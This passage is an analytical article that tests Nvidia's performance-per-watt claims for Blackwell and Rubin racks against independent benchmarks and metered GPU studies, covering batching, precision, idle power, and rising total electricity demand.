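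In *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric*, Nvidia calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed", but adds that any single number tells only part of the story. Its own ratios for the GB300 rack over Hopper bear out the second remark. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* has three of them, and Nvidia's August 2026 technical post has three more:

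| Model | Test | GB300's gain per megawatt or per watt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | InferenceX, February 2026 | up to 50-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | InferenceX, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, against H200 | up to 40-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | InferenceX | up to 25-fold |
| GLM5.1 | InferenceX | up to 20-fold |
| Kimi K2.6 | InferenceX | up to 10-fold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX, against H200 | up to 15-fold |
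| Kimi K3 | AgentX, against H200 | about 80-fold |

AgentX is the part of InferenceX that replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra introduced it in *AgentX* (2026) because they considered fixed-length prompts and answers an inaccurate model of real traffic. Nvidia says the rack's advantage grows with model size, and Kimi K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the gain is lower for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, than for the smaller DeepSeek-R1.

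### Blackwell to Rubin, July 2026

In February, Nvidia forecast that Rubin would produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a result of about that size on 21 July. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, made the measurement by running DeepSeek-R1 on a Rubin rack and a GB200 rack. Both ran at FP4 with the same main serving techniques, so precision did not favour the newer system this time.

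*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) pointed out that the GB200 results dated from 2025 and so used older software. Rubin's tenfold lead applies only at around 150 tokens per second per user. Against those same 2025 results, its lead was less than threefold at low speeds and about sixfold at 200 tokens per second per user.

Ibarra and colleagues then compared Rubin with a GB300 rack running July 2026 software. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many near 200. At 300 the ratio was 5.4, but there the GB300 was at the last, barely usable point of its range. (The article's introduction gives the 5.4 as a lead over the GB200, which cannot reach 300 at all.)

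Rubin's software was new in July, so the older baseline, which measures Blackwell at a similar age, may better predict how the two generations will compare once both mature. Ibarra and colleagues partly accept this, and note that a small, old model such as DeepSeek-R1 should, if anything, favour Blackwell. But anyone buying hardware in July 2026 could run that month's software on it. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's data, which came from a pre-production rack.

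The millionfold claim also depends on the choice of baseline. Nvidia's 50-fold gain over Hopper already includes a good deal of software work on Blackwell, so multiplying it by a tenfold gain measured from 2025 software would count some of that work twice.

At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin delivered 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, or about 10 joules per token. The GB300 would need about 56 joules. Rubin's figure is not directly comparable with the 0.4 joules Huang claimed for Blackwell in 2024, which is 25 times lower. Serving each user at 300 tokens per second requires small batches. CoreWeave's power figure also includes the GPUs that read the prompts, but its token count excludes the prompt tokens. With 8,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, counting them all would reduce the 10 joules to a little over 1. The power figure also covers everything a data centre has to supply,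 including cooling, and the two energy figures are for different models.

The energy figures are lower at the speed where the tenfold claim holds. In *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, Mujtaba (2026) gives 800,000 tokens per second for Rubin and 80,000 for the GB200, both "at The Same 150MW". The 150 must be the speed in tokens per second per user, because 800,000 tokens per second from 150 megawatts would make Rubin far less efficient at that speed than at 300 tokens per second per user. If the throughput figures are per megawatt, Rubin uses 1.25 joules per token and the GB200 uses 12.5.

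### Thirtyfold again

A month later Nvidia claimed a larger gain, this time over a newer Blackwell rack, the GB300. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, put Rubin's throughput per megawatt at up to 30 times the GB300's when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia took the measurement itself with the AgentX workload and said SemiAnalysis had yet to review it.

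SemiAnalysis expected Rubin results to reach its InferenceX benchmark by the end of August. In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) listed Rubin among the systems InferenceX covers, but this does not confirm the 30-fold figure, which is still based on Nvidia's own measurement.

A separate result from November has enough detail to work out the energy. MLPerf Endpoints is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and it also tests agents. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives these figures for Kimi K3, with Rubin's still provisional:

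| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Joules per token, calculated | 2.4 | 27 |

The gain per watt is 11-fold at a more ordinary speed than the 160 tokens per second in the August claim. The gain per GPU is larger, at 28-fold, because each Rubin GPU accounts for about 3.2 kilowatts of the system's power, compared with 1.25 kilowatts for each GB300.

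The GB300 system was handling one request per GPU, while Rubin was handling 32. The 45,000-fold claim involves a similar but larger gap between Pascal and Blackwell. Nvidia chose a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second per user for the comparison, and the GB300 may not have been able to handle many more requests without falling below it. A lower minimum would probably have let the GB300 handle more requests at once and reduced Rubin's lead.

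### What moves the ratios

Five choices affect every comparison of this kind:

| Choice | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | One system, from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user | Throughput per GPU falls about 30-fold |
| Software | GB300 at 150 tokens per second per user, with multi-token prediction added | Cost per token falls about 21-fold |
| Input and output length | GB200 against H200, from long prompts to short ones | Gain falls from 18-fold to under 8-fold |
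| Precision | GB300 against H100, from FP4 against FP8 to FP8 for both | Maximum gain falls from 100-fold to 65-fold |
| Power counted | GB300 against H200, from per GPU to per megawatt | Gain falls from about 41-fold to 24-fold |

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports the interactivity result, which is as large as the gains Nvidia has claimed for a whole new generation. Nvidia can legitimately choose a fast setting, since some customers pay extra for speed. But old hardware looks worst near its top speed, so the largest ratios tend to occur there.

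Multi-token prediction, the software technique in the table, lets a model predict several tokens ahead and check them in one pass. Patel and colleagues found that it cut the GB300's cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at that speed, without new chips. Ordinary software updates also improve performance. In February Nvidia credited its software with making the GB200 up to five times faster on low-latency work in four months. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reported a fourfold rise in the GB200's performance per watt from software. On DeepSeek V4, Nvidia says performance per watt rose by up to five times in a single month. A comparison between two generations can therefore change severalfold if the results for one are a few months old.

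The power figures in the table come from a test of how many coding agents a system can support at once. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 supports 57.5 agents per GPU and the H200 supports 1.4. The GB300's relative lead is smaller per megawatt, at 61,400 agents to the H200's 2,600.

Benchmarks calculate throughput "per megawatt" in different ways. InferenceX normally divides output tokens by the power of the GPUs that generate them, so SemiAnalysis had to recalculate its results before comparing them with CoreWeave's. AgentX uses provisioned power, which is the power an operator sets aside, while the MLPerf result uses operating power. Nvidia says its power-management software can let operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same provisioned megawatt. That would raise throughput per provisioned megawatt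 even if energy per token stayed the same.

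## What measurements on real GPUs show

Most of the energy figures so far come from dividing a system's speed by its rated power or by the power an operator sets aside for it. Researchers have also read the power sensors inside Nvidia's GPUs while language models were running. These sensors measure the power the GPUs actually draw, but they leave out CPUs, networks and cooling, and the academic studies use far smaller systems than an NVL72 rack.

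### Blackwell against Hopper at equal speed

The largest such comparison, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested 46 models, including image and video generators, on H100 and B200 GPUs in 1,858 configurations. It ran the language models on vLLM, a common open-source serving program, and counted energy only once the system was under a steady full load. It then compared each chip's lowest-energy configuration that kept the delay between tokens within a set limit.

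The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons. Results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more, with a median reduction of 35%, or about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule. That median gain is close to the 47% increase in FP16 arithmetic per watt that Patel and Nishball calculated from the GB200's specifications.

A gain of 1.5-fold is far below the 50-fold that NVIDIA still advertised in June 2026 for the GB300 rack over Hopper. Several differences between the tests help explain this:

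- The H100 setups that Chung and colleagues describe have at most eight GPUs, which fit in one server. Hopper therefore never had to send results over the slow network between servers, where the NVL72 has its biggest advantage.
- DeepSeek-R1, the model behind the 50-fold figure, takes up about 671 gigabytes at FP8. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them.
- The delay limits were 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds, or 20, 10 and 4 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's figure probably applies near 116.
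- Both chips ran each model at the same precision, so Blackwell got no credit for switching to FP4.

Both results can be right. An operator serving a medium-sized model from one server at modest speed should expect something like the 35% saving, while one serving a huge model very fast, the case Nvidia's "up to" figure describes, could save far more by moving to a rack.

Under the tightest delay limit, 50 milliseconds, two H100s used less energy per token than a single B200. Both setups ran Qwen 3 30B, a small mixture-of-experts model. The H100 pair could handle 128 requests at once within the limit, while the B200 could handle 64. Two B200s might have used less energy per token than the H100 pair.

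A baseline GPU that is short of memory can inflate the ratio. Drawing partly on Chung and colleagues' power readings, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The 1/W Law* that the B200 produces about 1.7 times as many tokens per joule as the H100 when serving a 70-billion-parameter model. Their estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 24 times, because they assumed that eight H100s would have room for only one request alongside the model, while eight B200s could hold 17. The 24 is not a usable forecast, because at 16 bits the model takes up 810 gigabytes and would not fit on eight H100s at all.

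Newer chips can also be slower. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compares eight-GPU servers with the B200 and the later B300, or "Blackwell Ultra". On Llama 3 70B, the B200 produced 24–27% more tokens per second, although the B300 has a higher power rating. Software explains at least some of the B300's weaker performance. Two servers with identical B300s differed by a factor of 2.1 in time to first token because one ran a development version of vLLM. Zand and colleagues did not test FP4, the B300's main strength, and published energy efficiency only for image models.

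### The same GPU with more requests

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of batch size on one H100. The models answered 100 school maths problems, and Verma divided the GPU's total energy, including its idle draw, by the number of tokens written:

| Model | Joules per token, batch 1 | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Reduction, 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 47-fold |
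| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 44-fold |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 43-fold |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit storage | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.227 | 36-fold |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 32-fold |

Verma's summary gives the reduction as 43 to 47 times, which is true of the three ordinary 16-bit models but not of the other two.

The reduction is so large because a GPU uses a lot of power even under a light load. In the readings that Chen and colleagues used, an H100 drew about 300 watts when handling one request and 600 watts when handling 128 at once, so power per request fell about 64-fold.

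Comparing an H100 serving one request with an H100 serving 64 at once would therefore show a gain of more than 40-fold with no change in hardware. The 45,000-fold claim appears to include a similar comparison, with about three conversations on Pascal and hundreds on Blackwell. Verma's models were small enough for a single GPU, so the result cannot show how much of Nvidia's figure comes from this difference in load, but it does make the estimated utilisation factor of 180 more plausible.

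Most of the saving comes from the first few requests. Going from 1 request to 16 cut energy per token about 15-fold for the ordinary 16-bit models, and going from 16 to 64 cut it only another threefold. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a total improvement of two- to threefold between 32 and 1,024 requests on H100s. Chung and colleagues found a three- to fivefold improvement in their own tests.

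Long prompts also reduce the benefit of batching. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 with prompts of different lengths and ten-token outputs. With 512-token prompts, processing 16 requests together instead of one cut energy per token 6.3-fold. With 4,096-token prompts, the reduction was only 1.2-fold, because reading a long prompt already keeps the GPU busy.

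### Measured savings from lower precision

In measurements, halving the number of bits cuts energy per token by less than half, even though it doubles a chip's advertised peak speed. Niu and colleagues ran Llama 3 405B on a cluster of H100 servers and found that going from FP16 to FP8 cut energy per token by about 30%. Under the heaviest load, the energy for a batch fell from 45 to 32 kilojoules and speed rose from about 48 to 63 tokens per second.

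Generating 63 tokens per second uses less than 1% of those GPUs' peak arithmetic speed. Doubling the peak is unlikely to have made much difference, so most of the saving probably came from moving less data.

At small batch sizes FP8 can even cost energy. Chung and colleagues compared it with BF16, another 16-bit format, across several models:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Range of FP8's energy use | Median |
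|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 13% to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less |

FP8 needs extra steps to convert and scale numbers. With few requests, that work outweighs the cheaper arithmetic.

None of these studies measured the same model's energy use with both FP4 and higher-precision arithmetic. Chung and colleagues measured GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released in a 4-bit format, but they compared only BF16 and FP8 precision. The closest measurement is Verma's test of Qwen3-32B with parameters stored in 4 bits and arithmetic still done in 16 bits. This saved 36% of the energy at batch size 1 and 24% at batch size 64. Storing parameters in fewer bits helps most when few requests share each read of the model.

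If each halving of precision saved 30% of the energy per token, going from FP16 to FP4 would roughly double the tokens per joule, compared with the fourfold rise in peak speed. Blackwell's built-in support for FP4 might save more, but showing that would require a metered comparison.

### Old chips on the meter

No published study appears to have measured the energy a large language model uses on a P100, the first chip in Nvidia's series. *Benchmarking LLMs on Ollama with Nvidia Tesla P100*, by the hosting company Database Mart, tested only speed, and reports that one card generated 49.66 tokens per second with Llama 2 7B. A P100 is rated at 250 or 300 watts, so the card used at most about five or six joules per token.

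Verma's H100 used 4.0 to 4.7 joules per token for slightly larger models when serving one request at a time. The comparison favors the P100, because Ollama, the program used in the speed test, usually runs models in compressed 4-bit form, while Verma's models ran at 16 bits. Even so, for one user and a small model, the H100's advantage is far smaller than the thousandfold differences in Nvidia's series. The test is weak evidence about the figure of 17,000 joules for GPT-4, because that model would need hundreds of P100s.

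In *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the V100, from the next generation. They ran LLaMA 65B on 8 to 32 of these GPUs, with batches of 64 to 512 requests, and reported about 3 to 4 joules per output token. That is probably too low, because they put total power at about 300 watts for 8 GPUs and 1,000 watts for 32, or less than 40 watts each, even though their monitoring showed the GPUs busy 95% of the time. At the full 250 watts per GPU, the figure would have been roughly 20 to 30 joules.

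An estimate for a second V100 system falls in the same range. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which the team built for about $32,000 and ran for a year. The paper's throughput figures imply that 16 cards generated about 192 tokens per second with LLaMA-70B, or 25 joules per token at 300 watts per card.

Nvidia's figure for GPT-4 on Volta, the V100's generation, is 1,200 joules per token. By outside estimates, GPT-4 uses about four times as many parameters per token as LLaMA-70B, so simple scaling would give about 100 joules. The gain from Volta to Blackwell would then be 250-fold instead of 3,000-fold. This scaling is crude, because GPT-4 would fill the memory of more than 100 V100s, even in the larger version, and Nvidia may have required faster replies or longer prompts. But the result is consistent with the other evidence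 that Nvidia's older systems were nearly idle.

The old chips still do badly with large models. Cao and colleagues calculated that, with average grid electricity, second-hand systems emit about 4 times as much carbon per token as current hardware for an 8-billion-parameter model and over 40 times as much for a 70-billion-parameter one. These ratios include emissions from manufacturing, so they are only a rough guide to energy.

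Samsi and colleagues found that an A100 ran LLaMA 7B about twice as fast as a V100, from the previous generation, but drew more power, so energy per token fell by less than half. Nvidia's figures for GPT-4 fall eightfold between the same two generations. *GreenLLM* (2024) found that the V100 tended to use less energy per token than the A100 for models of 300 million and one billion parameters.

### Energy per token and energy per answer

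Fewer joules per token can go with more joules per request. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, each batch has a fixed energy cost, mostly for reading the prompts, and a further cost for each step of writing:

batch energy = fixed energy + tokens written per request × energy per step

energy per token = batch energy ÷ (number of requests × tokens written per request)

A one-billion-parameter Llama model running on an H200 answered a batch of 16 requests with 4,096-token prompts. When the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token, the usual efficiency measure, fell about tenfold, from 7.46 joules to 0.72, because the fixed energy use was spread over more tokens. The energy for the whole batch rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, so each request used about five times as much energy.

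Very long answers use more energy per token. For Llama 3.1 8B with short prompts, energy per token rose from 0.55 joules at 128 tokens of output to 2.36 at 8,192. Generating each token involves processing all the earlier ones, so each step takes more work as the answer grows. Vellaisamy and colleagues used a research library instead of an optimised serving program, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute values.

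Reasoning models use more energy per answer because they write out long chains of working first. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary chat with hard science questions on the B200. The science answers averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules each, against 717 tokens and 184 joules for chat. They used about 25 times the energy for about ten times the tokens, because long answers also fill up memory and force smaller batches. That increase in energy is much larger than the median saving from replacing an H100 with a B200.

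Estimates for commercial services show the same effect. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in the Microsoft study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (*Joule*), estimate that a typical query to a large, well-run service uses 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules. They estimate that long reasoning or agent queries use more than ten times as much, and conclude that total consumption can more than double if these make up 10% of queries. If each used 12 times the usual energy, for example, the total would be 2.1 times what it was before.

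Energy per token also doesn't measure the quality of the output. In Verma's measurements, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model used about a third as much energy per token as the 32-billion-parameter one, but this saves energy only if the smaller model can do the job. Lower precision can also reduce quality, though to a lesser extent. Storing Llama 3.1 8B in Nvidia's 4-bit format lowered its score on school maths problems from 85.8% to 82.0%, and on a general knowledge test from 57.7% to 56.4%. At equal energy per answer, the maths loss would add about 5% to the energy per correct answer, offsetting only a small part of a 30% saving. The loss could be larger on harder tasks.

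### Idle time, cooling and total electricity use

Operators also pay for power when their systems are idle. *The problem with energy per token* (2026), from Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of a data-centre standards body, acknowledges that energy per token relates energy to useful output, which a power reading alone cannot do. But the same cluster's output can vary widely depending on how its owner configures and uses it. In *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), Uptime adds that published benchmarks often reflect highly optimised, busy systems, while company deployments may have uneven demand and long idle periods.

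In Verma's measurements, the H100 drew 259 watts when serving 64 requests with Qwen3-8B and 69 watts when idle. If it were busy only 10% of the time, each token would take about 0.34 joules instead of 0.10.

GPU sensors also don't measure the power used by the rest of the data centre. Chung and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 50–70% of a data centre's power, so the full energy per token would be 1.4 to 2 times the GPU figure.

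Rising demand offsets gains in efficiency. A 54% increase in tokens would cancel the median energy saving that Chung and colleagues measured when moving from H100s to B200s. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that better models, software and hardware together could cut energy use 8- to 20-fold and keep demand manageable. Axios, by contrast, cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led England to burn more coal. Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, told Axios that AI's total energy footprint is growing every year and that the company expects this to continue.

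Nvidia responds with the same argument it makes about revenue, that power is capped, so efficiency raises output. In a blog post that Axios quoted, Huang wrote that energy "sets the ceiling on how much intelligence can be produced at all". This is correct for a single site. At the median saving, a 100-megawatt data centre that replaced its H100s with B200s could produce about 54% more tokens while still using 100 megawatts.

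The gain then increases output and saves no electricity. A limit on one site doesn't limit the industry, because companies can build more sites, and cheaper tokens give them more reason to do that.
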